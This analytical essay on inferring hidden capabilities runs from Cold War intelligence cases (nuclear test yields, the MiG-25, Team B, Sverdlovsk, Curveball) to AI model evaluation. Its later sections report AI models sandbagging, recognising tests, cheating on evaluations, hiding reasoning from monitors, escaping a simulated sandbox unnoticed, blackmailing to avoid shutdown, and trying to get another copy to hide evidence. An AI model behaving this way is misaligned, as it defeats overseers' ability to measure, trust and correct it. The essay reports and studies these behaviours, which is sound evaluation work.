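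The two governments kept the official results confidential, but according to figures that reached the press that autumn, the Americans' on-site measurement was about 115 kilotons. The explosion's magnitude was about 6.0, which corresponds to about 370 kilotons with the Nevada constants and about 117 with the Semipalatinsk constants. Because the Semipalatinsk estimate nearly matched the on-site measurement, this one explosion did more to settle the argument than a decade of distant recordings.

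The Reagan administration had wanted to use CORRTEX for every test above 50 kilotons, and claimed it was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that seismology could be about as accurate once it had been calibrated with a few explosions at the Soviet site. Seismology also did not require foreign technicians at every test, and it could detect a secret explosion elsewhere, which CORRTEX could not. Seismologists could also compare surface waves and waves trapped in the earth's crust, which take different paths from P waves, so heat in the mantle does not affect them in the same way.

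The Senate approved the treaty in September 1990. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban had deliberately exaggerated the uncertainty. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which campaigned for a ban, so they were not neutral about motives. Their account of the physics matches Livermore's and doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

A correction for a test site remains open to dispute until someone has calibrated the site. After India's nuclear tests of 11 May 1998, American seismologists applied the Semipalatinsk constants and got yields well below India's official figures. Sikka (2009), in *On Yields of May 11, 1998 Indian explosions*, replied that signals from the Indian site are about 0.4 magnitude units weaker than signals from Semipalatinsk, and that the recordings were consistent with about 60 kilotons. With a slope of 0.75, a shift of 0.4 multiplies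 the yield by 3.4. Sikka had worked on the Indian weapons programme, so the request for a correction came from the claimant's side. He may be right about the geology, but no outsider has measured an explosion at that site from close by, and India's stated yields can't be used for calibration because they are the figures in dispute.

### A defector's aircraft and a visit to a laser site

Photographs can show how many weapons a rival has, as satellite images did for the supposed missile gap around 1960, but they are less good at showing how well a weapon works. In the early 1970s American analysts had pictures of a new Soviet aircraft, the MiG-25, with huge engines and broad wings, and radar had tracked it at about three times the speed of sound. Many concluded that it was an agile fighter that could beat anything in the West. An American aircraft with those wings and engines might well have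 been that capable if it were built from light alloys and titanium.

On 6 September 1976 Viktor Belenko, a Soviet pilot, defected by landing his MiG-25 at Hakodate in northern Japan. American and Japanese engineers took the plane apart before Japan sent it home in crates. They found it was mostly steel. It needed the big wings to lift its own weight, it turned badly, and flying at top speed risked wrecking the engines. The Soviets had built an interceptor, meant to climb fast and shoot down bombers in a straight chase. Its radar used old-fashioned valves but was powerful enough to overcome a good deal of jamming.

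The analysts had been right about the aircraft's speed but wrong about its agility, because they had made a wrong assumption about the metal. More overhead photographs would not have corrected the error, since steel and titanium can look alike in them. The inspection settled the question for that version of the aircraft. Within a few years, the Soviet Union had fitted a new radar to the MiG-25, which made some of what the engineers had learned at Hakodate out of date.

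In the 1980s the Pentagon's booklet *Soviet Military Power* warned that lasers at Sary Shagan, a test site in Kazakhstan, could interfere with American satellites. Analysts could see domes, laboratories and power supplies in satellite images, but a research laser also needs all of those, so they were weak evidence of a weapon. In July 1989 the Soviet government let a group of American members of Congress, scientists and journalists inside. The lasers they saw had at most about a hundredth of the power of the large chemical laser the United States was testing in New Mexico. They could have tracked a satellite or measured its distance, but they were much too weak to destroy one.

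The visit to Sary Shagan was weaker evidence than the MiG-25. The hosts could have moved equipment or kept a better laser elsewhere, whereas Belenko's superiors had not chosen which aircraft he would bring or prepared it for inspection. But later accounts by Soviet engineers support the visitors. The programme had begun as an attempt to shoot down missiles and had never produced a laser strong enough to do it. The Pentagon was right that the Soviets wanted a laser weapon, but it mistook the buildings for a sign that they were close to having one.

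### CAISI's model of ability and difficulty

Governments now have similar arguments about how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model, V4 Pro. By the company's own figures, it was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) tested it the same month and judged it level with GPT-5, about eight months behind the leading American models.

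A gap in months is an indirect measurement too. CAISI begins with a table of which models solved which tasks, and has to turn it into a single figure for each model. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for school examinations, with the AI models as the students and the tasks as the questions. In the simplest version, which CAISI chose, each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and

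probability that model i solves task j = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has an even chance of solving it. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that make the actual successes and failures most probable. A task gets a high difficulty if few models solved it, and a model gets a high ability if it solved many tasks, allowing for how hard they were.

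Placing models on a common scale of ability is useful when they have taken different tests. A model from 2024 may have faced only easy tasks and one from 2026 only hard ones, but the two can be compared through other models that took both sets. A score of 40% on the hard set may indicate more ability than 80% on the easy one. If two models took exactly the same questions, the scale adds little to a comparison of their total scores. CAISI used this method with 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

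On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, then the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 multiplies the odds by about 14. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76%. CAISI then calculated the eight-month gap by finding when the best American model had an ability like V4's.

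The statistical model assumes that a single number can describe ability, which fits V4 rather badly. V4 scored 96% on one mathematics competition, the same as GPT-5.5, but 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and 44% to 78% on PortBench, a test of rewriting a program in another computer language. V4's overall score averages tests where it roughly matches GPT-5.5 with tests where it is far behind, so it is a poor guide to its performance on either kind.

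### The choice of tasks and the cost comparison

CAISI gives V4's score as 800 plus or minus 28. That margin covers random variation in which tasks a model solves, but not the choice of benchmarks. If V4 were level with Opus 4.6, as DeepSeek's selection of benchmarks suggests, its score would be about 200 points higher, seven times the stated margin.

CAISI is an American government body that found American models ahead, so people are likely to question its choice of tests. CAISI says it committed to the whole set before it saw the results. Two of the tests, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 it used, were not public, so V4 was unlikely to have seen the questions in training. CAISI ran V4 on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on a science test.

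These are good precautions against picking tests by their results, but a set of tests chosen in advance can still favour one side. CAISI gave equal weight to cyber, software, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. An assessor who cared mostly about mathematics and science would have found a much smaller gap in the same data. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek's own figures were high because its model had seen the questions. V4 also did badly on CAISI's hacking puzzles, even though they are public. The private tests and the puzzles mostly demand long, unfamiliar work, and V4 may simply be worse at that.

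The way an assessor runs a model can itself bias the results. When CAISI later tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it used a special prompt from the developer for the mathematics tests and found scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI gives all models the same standard agent program and a fixed budget for the longer tasks. That makes the comparison fair in one sense, but if the program happens to suit American models better, adding more tasks would not correct the bias.

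The cost comparison is easier to fault, because it excluded the expensive American models and therefore can't show how much a customer would save by switching from one of them to V4. CAISI wanted an American model of similar ability and price, so it removed those that did significantly worse than V4 on public tests and those that cost significantly more per token (the unit of text for which companies charge). Only GPT-5.4 mini was left. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less expensive to 41% more.

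AISI did compare V4 with an expensive model. On tasks that both models always solved, it calculated that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 cost $0.28, a ratio of about 45. AISI used advertised prices and ran V4 through other providers, so the real ratio may differ, but hardly by enough to match CAISI's result. CAISI's comparison suits a buyer who has already decided on a cheap model, while AISI's is the relevant one for someone worried that criminals will get strong hacking tools at low cost. Both comparisons left out tasks that only one of the models could solve, so they omit the cost of failed attempts at those tasks.

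### Why the estimates of the gap differ

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. This does not contradict CAISI's figure of eight months, because AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones and tested only cyber skills, while CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones.

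AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill, with five attempts per task. It also tested them on its cyber ranges, including the 32-step attack that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to finish. On the short tasks, V4 matched a model five months older. On the ranges, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models for cyber even when it was new. V4's lag on the ranges was therefore more than seven months, which is outside AISI's headline figure. That figure describes GLM-5.2 better.

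GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, gives the best check on the two agencies because both tested its cyber skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found them similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February, and AISI found the same on its short tasks. The agencies used different questions, so their agreement on a lag of about four months is stronger evidence than a repeat of either agency's tests would have been. Later that year, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, took the lead among open-weight models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's own index of cyber skills and placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

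| Assessor | Model | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Benchmarks the company chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro | Five fields combined | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | Cyber range | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several fields combined | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | About 4 months |
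| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber range | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |

Both models did worse on the range than on the short tasks. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges and can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. A model that only loses track of long plans could still help an attacker, because a human could do the planning and leave the individual steps to the model.

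On general ability, Epoch AI has found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen, so CAISI's figure for V4 is not unusual. Other measures make the two countries look nearly level. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7% between their best models, citing Stanford University's AI Index. That percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores were rising, just as a seismic magnitude gives little information about yield without the constants for the site. On tests where every good model scores above 90%, the gap will be small however different the models are.

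Measuring a lag in months also has a drawback, because the figure depends on how fast the leaders were improving. A follower can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows. In June, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on cyber, but it scored 21% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview, which had appeared in April, scored 57%. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump, and Kimi K3 still trailed the leaders in July.

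### What open weights show and what they hide

CAISI could test V4 and GLM-5.2 much as the engineers at Hakodate tested the MiG-25. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from a public website and ran them on its own servers, so Z.ai could not see the questions or swap the model. An assessor with the weights can also retrain the model or study its internal calculations.

An assessor has to decide which version of a model to test and how to test it. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers, and checked it against two published scores to make sure that the compression did little harm. CAISI did not test copies from which someone had removed the trained refusals, though GLM-5.2 never refused on ten of the ExploitBench tasks. UK AISI got past V4's occasional refusals by asking again. It made no special effort to draw out the open models'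 full capability, so its results probably understate that capability slightly.

A model's weights come with no record of the text used to train it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) alleged in November that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities taken from American models, for example by training on their answers. If so, the gap between American and Chinese models would partly reflect how quickly a Chinese company can copy, and it might widen if American companies found a way to stop the copying. To settle this, an assessor would need the developer's training records or the American companies' logs of who had been querying their models.

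The committee also warned that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. A developer could train a model to write flawed code only when a particular phrase appears, and an assessor who never tried the phrase would see nothing wrong. Having the weights makes it easier to search for such behavior, but nobody yet knows how to determine everything a model will do from its billions of parameters.

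Evaluators also cannot learn from the weights what a company has kept back. The engineers who examined Belenko's aircraft could not tell from it what the Soviet Union would build next, and DeepSeek may have a stronger model that it has not released. The leading American companies certainly have such models. CAISI's eight-month gap is between released models, and the gap between the best models inside the laboratories could be shorter or longer.

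## What a failure to find something shows, and when the tested system misleads

An assessor who searches for a hidden capability and finds nothing has learned something, but how much depends on the quality of the search. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that a rival does or doesn't have a certain weapon. A search that would find a real weapon 60% of the time would miss it 40% of the time. If there is no weapon, the search is certain to find nothing. The null result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 ÷ 1, and the odds fall from 1:1 to 0.40:1:

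probability after the null result = 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 1) ≈ 29%

If the probability that a weapon exists starts at 50%, a failed search that had a 95% chance of finding it lowers that probability to 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or about 5%. A search with no chance of finding it leaves the probability at 50%, however long it takes. Two failed searches that each had a 60% chance lower it to about 14%, but only if they would fail for different reasons. If both rely on satellite photographs and the weapon is underground, the second search adds no information.

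A search that finds nothing is evidence for a capability only if searches are more likely to find nothing when the capability exists than when it doesn't. This can happen when innocent activity normally leaves traces that people hiding a capability would remove.

### Team B and Soviet submarine detection

In 1976 George Bush, then director of central intelligence, allowed a panel of outside experts known as Team B to challenge the intelligence agencies' annual estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. One dispute was about American missile submarines, which were safe as long as the Soviet navy could not find them in the open ocean. Navies mostly detected submarines by sound, and Soviet listening equipment was poor. But since the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had spent heavily on other methods, such as sensing a submarine's magnetism or its wake. In their 1975 estimate, the agencies gave this research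 little chance of success in the next ten years.

Team B replied in *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) that after so much effort the absence of a deployed system was "difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one without the Americans noticing.

This argument is only partly right, as some invented figures show. Suppose that, before looking, an analyst sees a 40% chance that the research has produced nothing usable, a 45% chance of a working system that the Americans would notice, and a 15% chance of one they would not. Finding nothing rules out the system they would notice. The chance of a hidden system then rises from 15% to 27% (15 ÷ 55), so Team B had a reason to take the idea more seriously. But the chance that any working system exists falls from 60% to 27%. By far the most likely explanation is that the research had not worked, which Team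 B didn't mention in its passage on the missing system.

Team B had a stronger case when it attacked the agencies' confidence. In every estimate since 1971, the agencies had admitted that the Americans knew too little about the Soviet research, and the United States did little work of this kind itself. A search under those conditions could easily miss something. American engineers had also doubled the range of magnetic detection to a mile or more, so progress was possible. Team B asked for a review by scientists of "indisputable neutrality" and claimed only that the chance of Soviet success was not zero. The agencies had also underestimated Soviet forces before. In 1964 they forecast 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, and the actual number was 1,371.

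The Soviet navy equipped attack submarines with a wake detector called SOKS (GeoGarage, 2017). According to IBTimes UK, Western experts had usually dismissed as propaganda Russian claims to be able to follow American submarines. The experts were probably too dismissive, but a device that follows a wake once a submarine has come across it falls far short of finding a whole fleet in the open ocean, which was the only capability the agencies had doubted.

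That capability never appeared. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA estimator, reviewed the episode in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* and found virtually all of Team B's criticisms wrong. For example, the team expected about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but there were 235. The CIA was not a neutral publisher, because Team B had targeted it, but the number of bombers is a matter of fact. Garthoff is a little unfair about the submarines. He writes that Team B was alarmed by a lack of intelligence on Soviet development work, but the team had cited plenty of such intelligence and was alarmed by the lack of a finished system.

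Team B was instructed to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the agencies thought. The organisers deliberately chose members who already took a gloomy view. They would very probably have answered yes regardless of the truth, so their answer was weak evidence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) found that the choice of members had settled the outcome in advance, though it supported outside review in principle. Two other B Teams dealt with narrower technical questions and had a more useful exchange with the agencies. American analysts repeated the error about hidden weapons in 2002, when they took a lack of evidence in Iraq as a sign of successful concealment.

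### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected an accident at Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city, which would have meant the Soviet Union was probably breaking the 1972 treaty against biological weapons.

Until then, Western analysts had completely missed the Soviet production of such weapons, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. Their failure to find it was weak evidence that it did not exist, because a factory that grows bacteria for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. When an émigré newspaper reported an accident, the analysts went back to old satellite pictures and intercepted messages. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and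 Blanton, 2001) recounts that the analysts found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister.

The agencies also drew a sound inference from an absence. In March 1980, the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* noted that Soviet authorities usually announced natural epidemics but had kept silent about this one. To use invented figures, if they kept quiet about 90% of military accidents and 30% of natural epidemics, their silence would triple the odds that this was an accident rather than a natural epidemic. Team B had no such record of normal behaviour to compare with. The committee concluded that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons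 stocks, but saw too little evidence that the laboratory was still producing them.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to look at the evidence, had good reasons to doubt this account. Experts then believed that people who inhale anthrax fall ill within days, yet the deaths continued for nearly two months. The agencies attributed the later deaths to meat from infected cattle, but Meselson saw no evidence of the intestinal disease that such meat would cause. The same agencies had accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, and investigations Meselson took part in failed to support the charge.

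Another of his reasons was weaker. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk that April told him he had noticed nothing unusual. In a city of more than a million people, a foreigner might have had a 10% chance of hearing about an outbreak that the authorities were hiding. If so, the professor's report should lower a probability of 50% only to about 47%.

In April 1988 Soviet scientists presented the meat explanation, with some autopsy data, at meetings Meselson had arranged in the United States. Meselson called it "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax, and he told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. But the Soviet government had chosen what to show and still kept foreign investigators out of the city. CIA analysts remained unconvinced. They noted, for instance, that the Soviets explained the high number of male victims by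 saying the man of the house got the largest portion of meat.

In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city that June and again in 1993. Victims' tissue showed the damage typical of inhaled anthrax. The team also mapped where the victims had been, and *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) reported that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, livestock had died along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak.

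The map was far better evidence than either side had previously had. Contaminated meat would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it, and the victims would almost certainly not have lined up downwind of a laboratory by chance. The investigators also learned of experiments from the 1950s in which inhaled anthrax took weeks to cause illness, so inhalation could explain the late deaths too.

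The agencies were right about the source but wrong about the meat, and some of their reports described an explosion that never happened. Staff had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replaced it, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. The size of the release is still disputed. American military intelligence estimated up to ten kilograms of spores, while Meselson's team calculated between a few milligrams and a gram. A gram could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allowed, so the map alone does not prove that Compound 19 was a weapons plant. The evidence for that comes mainly from Yeltsin and from Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, who said the compound produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

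### Why a weak score may hide a capability

When an AI model fails a test, how much the failure shows depends on how likely the test was to reveal the skill if the model had it. Poor elicitation lowers that likelihood, but an assessor can improve elicitation with better tools and more attempts.

Better tools may not help if the model deliberately underperforms, or if it behaves differently because it has recognised a test. Suppose a test would reveal a skill 95% of the time in a model that tries, and there is a 20% chance that a model with the skill would hold back. The chance of detecting the skill falls to 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. If the model was equally likely to have or lack the skill before the test, the probability that it has the skill after failing is 0.24 ÷ 1.24, or about 19%. An assessor who ignored the chance of holding back might have reported 5%. If the model holds back every time,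 repeating the test does not reduce this doubt.

Models often consider whether they are being tested. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's recent findings, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. That figure does not show how often the model behaved differently as a result. To find out, a tester would have to compare its behaviour with and without signs of a test.

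Studies of AI deception have often lacked such comparisons. In 2025 AISI researchers criticised many of them for relying on anecdotes, and likened them to 1970s studies that over-interpreted apes' use of sign language. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes the best-known example, an Anthropic experiment in which models threatened to expose a fictional man's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had closed off milder options until the threat was the model's best remaining move. One of them, Aengus Lynch, replied that the model could still have accepted its replacement. The experiment showed that models can behave this way, but gave little idea of how often they would in ordinary use.

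An assessor who treats every weak score as a sign of a hidden skill would repeat Team B's mistake. Most models that fail a test lack the skill. The assessor needs separate evidence to suspect that a model is hiding one, such as failures on easy questions when the model answers harder ones of the same kind, or scores that drop only when a high score would have consequences for the model.

### Why a strong score may be false

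A model can also score well without having the skill being tested. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defined cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that reaches the goal by an unintended shortcut, whether or not the model intends to deceive. AISI used another AI model to read the full record of each run in its cyber tests and flag such actions.

All five models in the study tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried in 67 of 475 runs. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, so AISI thinks training methods matter a good deal. The rates are minimums because the AI monitor may have missed some attempts.

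These attempts did not necessarily raise scores. AISI's staff also read the records by hand before publishing capability results, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has inflated them, though they could have missed some. At CAISI, Hamin and Edelman searched old test records in 2025 for cheating that had worked. They found it in at most 0.3% of runs on two widely used sets of tasks, but in 4.8% on one of CAISI's own, where models crashed a server instead of exploiting a particular flaw as intended. The true rates could be higher, because this search could also have missed some cheating.

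Asking a model afterwards what it did is not a reliable check. The models' answers did not consistently disclose what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The models may sometimes have misunderstood the rules.

Many models write out their reasoning as they work, but a tester who reads this text can still miss cheating. In 40% of the runs where GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, its reasoning showed no sign of it. The model cheated in 12.6% of all runs, so if honest runs never look suspicious, about 5% of the runs with clean reasoning still contain cheating. For Claude Opus 4.7, which cheated in 9.1% of runs, the figure is at least 8%, because in 87% of the cases where it cheated, it wrote no reasoning about the action in question. A tester who found nothing wrong in Opus 4.7's reasoning would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether it had cheated.

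### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can also make a measurement useless. METR, the independent evaluator, rates models by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, in some cases by extracting hidden information about the expected answer.

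METR (2026) therefore calculated the result in three ways:

| How METR counted runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The last interval, for GPT-5.6 Sol, runs from less than two working days to more than five working years, so its upper end is nearly 900 times its lower end. METR's earlier interval for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 75 to 350 minutes, a ratio of less than five. When METR left out the runs with cheating, it had no data for several of the long tasks that show where a strong model begins to fail.

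METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a user who needs the work done honestly. But this probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks properly without the shortcut. Counting cheating as success clearly overstates the model's ability. An official who wanted to know whether GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of its rivals could get either answer by choosing the rule. Under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

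METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from the long-term trend and other test scores that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. That seems reasonable, but OpenAI had supplied the other scores, so METR was relying partly on the claimant. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

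### Models that are harder to monitor

If tests before release can mislead, an assessor will want to watch what a model does afterwards. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's "monitorability" as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The technical report accompanying AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

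One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any reasoning, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Recent models are also better at keeping a particular subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often models do it unprompted.

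In another experiment, AISI told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. Some of the other attempts failed, so 45% is not the rate at which the monitor missed escapes. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

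OpenAI expects the same trend. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's own experiments, which suggest that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI relies on such monitoring when it argues that its models are safe, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

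All this makes good behaviour harder to interpret. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating partly reassuring, because a company that can detect and report open misbehaviour would probably also notice more serious misbehaviour. It said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

METR's worry resembles Team B's, and the same arithmetic applies. Suppose the next model has a 70% chance of having visible faults, a 25% chance of being sound and a 5% chance of hiding its faults. If testers see no faults, the chance of hidden ones rises from 5% to 17%, but the chance that the model is sound rises from 25% to 83%. METR's worry is reasonable as long as it takes both probabilities into account. METR also has direct evidence of concealment, which Team B lacked, because OpenAI's incident reports described attempts by the model to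 get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR says that ordinary tests before release cannot show whether a model has become better behaved or only better at avoiding detection, and that an assessor would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

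## Whether sources are independent, and how doubt is reported

An assessor who distrusts one test or report will look for others, and will feel surer if they agree. The agreement is worth much only if each source could have been wrong without the others being wrong too. Suppose an official puts the chance that a foreign state has a certain weapon at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Five reports of the weapon then arrive, each three times as likely to appear if it exists as if it doesn't. If five independent sources sent them, the official can multiply the ratios:

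odds = 1/4 × 3⁵ = 243/4, a probability of about 98%

If all five reports repeat one man's story, the official has only one piece of evidence:

odds = 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, a probability of about 43%

An official who doesn't know that the reports share an origin will therefore be almost certain of something that is more likely false than true.

Many sources are partly dependent, and then the official has to ask how surprising the new report is, given the earlier one:

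ratio for both = ratio for the first × (chance of the second, given the first, if the claim is true ÷ the same chance if it is false)

Suppose the second source is an exile from the same political group as the first. If the weapon exists, he tells the same story 90% of the time. If it doesn't, he still tells it 60% of the time, because he has heard it from the first source. His report multiplies the odds that the weapon exists by 1.5, whereas an independent report would multiply them by 3.

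### Curveball

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly wrote a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons for the president and Congress. They judged that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, was producing chemical weapons again, and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman, examined the evidence in 2005. Its *Case Study* of Iraq found that all these judgments were wrong.

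Almost all the agencies' information about the mobile plants came from one Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999. German intelligence officers questioned him but would not let American officers do so. They passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which turned it into nearly 100 separate reports and never checked whether he was reliable. In 2011 he admitted to a British newspaper that he had made the story up. The WMD Commission noticed a similar effect in the short intelligence articles that the president reads each morning, where daily articles on one subject seem to confirm one another even when they all rely on a single source.

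In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that an eyewitness and three other sources had described the mobile plants. The eyewitness was Curveball. The DIA had officially discredited another of the four almost a year earlier, but nobody had recalled his report, so analysts kept using it.

CIA analysts trusted Curveball partly because his story fitted what they already believed. This counted the same evidence twice, because their initial estimate of how likely his story was already reflected those beliefs. The fit would have been new evidence only if a liar was unlikely to think of mobile plants, but UN inspectors had been speculating about such plants for years.

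Some people inside the CIA had doubts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, an officer told the commission that he had warned the agency's director, George Tenet, by telephone not to rely on Curveball. He recalled Tenet answering "yeah, yeah" and saying he was exhausted. Tenet and his deputy did not remember any such warning. The doubts never reached Powell, who was then trying to remove weak material from his speech.

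### The aluminium tubes

The judgment about nuclear weapons depended mostly on Iraq's attempt to buy metal tubes. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was seeking large numbers of them, made of a strong aluminium alloy, and obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. The CIA thought the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at great speed to enrich it for a bomb. Experts at the Department of Energy thought Iraq more likely wanted them as casings for an 81-millimetre artillery rocket.

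The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as the casings of a rocket that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996, and were made of the same alloy. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Iraq would order such a close match 80% of the time if it wanted rockets and 2% of the time if it wanted centrifuges. The match then favours rockets by 40 to 1. An analyst who had been 90% sure of centrifuges should have lowered that to about 18%.

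The tubes could have been used in centrifuges, but they were poorly suited to it. Oak Ridge, one of the Energy Department's laboratories, found that a centrifuge built from them would do only a fifth to a quarter of the work of the prototype Iraq had built before the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such machines to make one bomb a year, but it was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000. The Energy Department noted that no country building a bomb with centrifuges had ever run that many.

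Every agency agreed that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges. The CIA reported this consensus to policymakers, and many analysts treated it as a reason to think that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. But the agencies had agreed only that this use was possible, not that it was more likely than use in rockets.

The CIA was also reassured by the army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, who thought it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. The center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, although the Energy Department had published them a year earlier. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. The center's opinion therefore looked like independent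 support for the CIA, although neither had checked the most important fact, the rocket's specifications.

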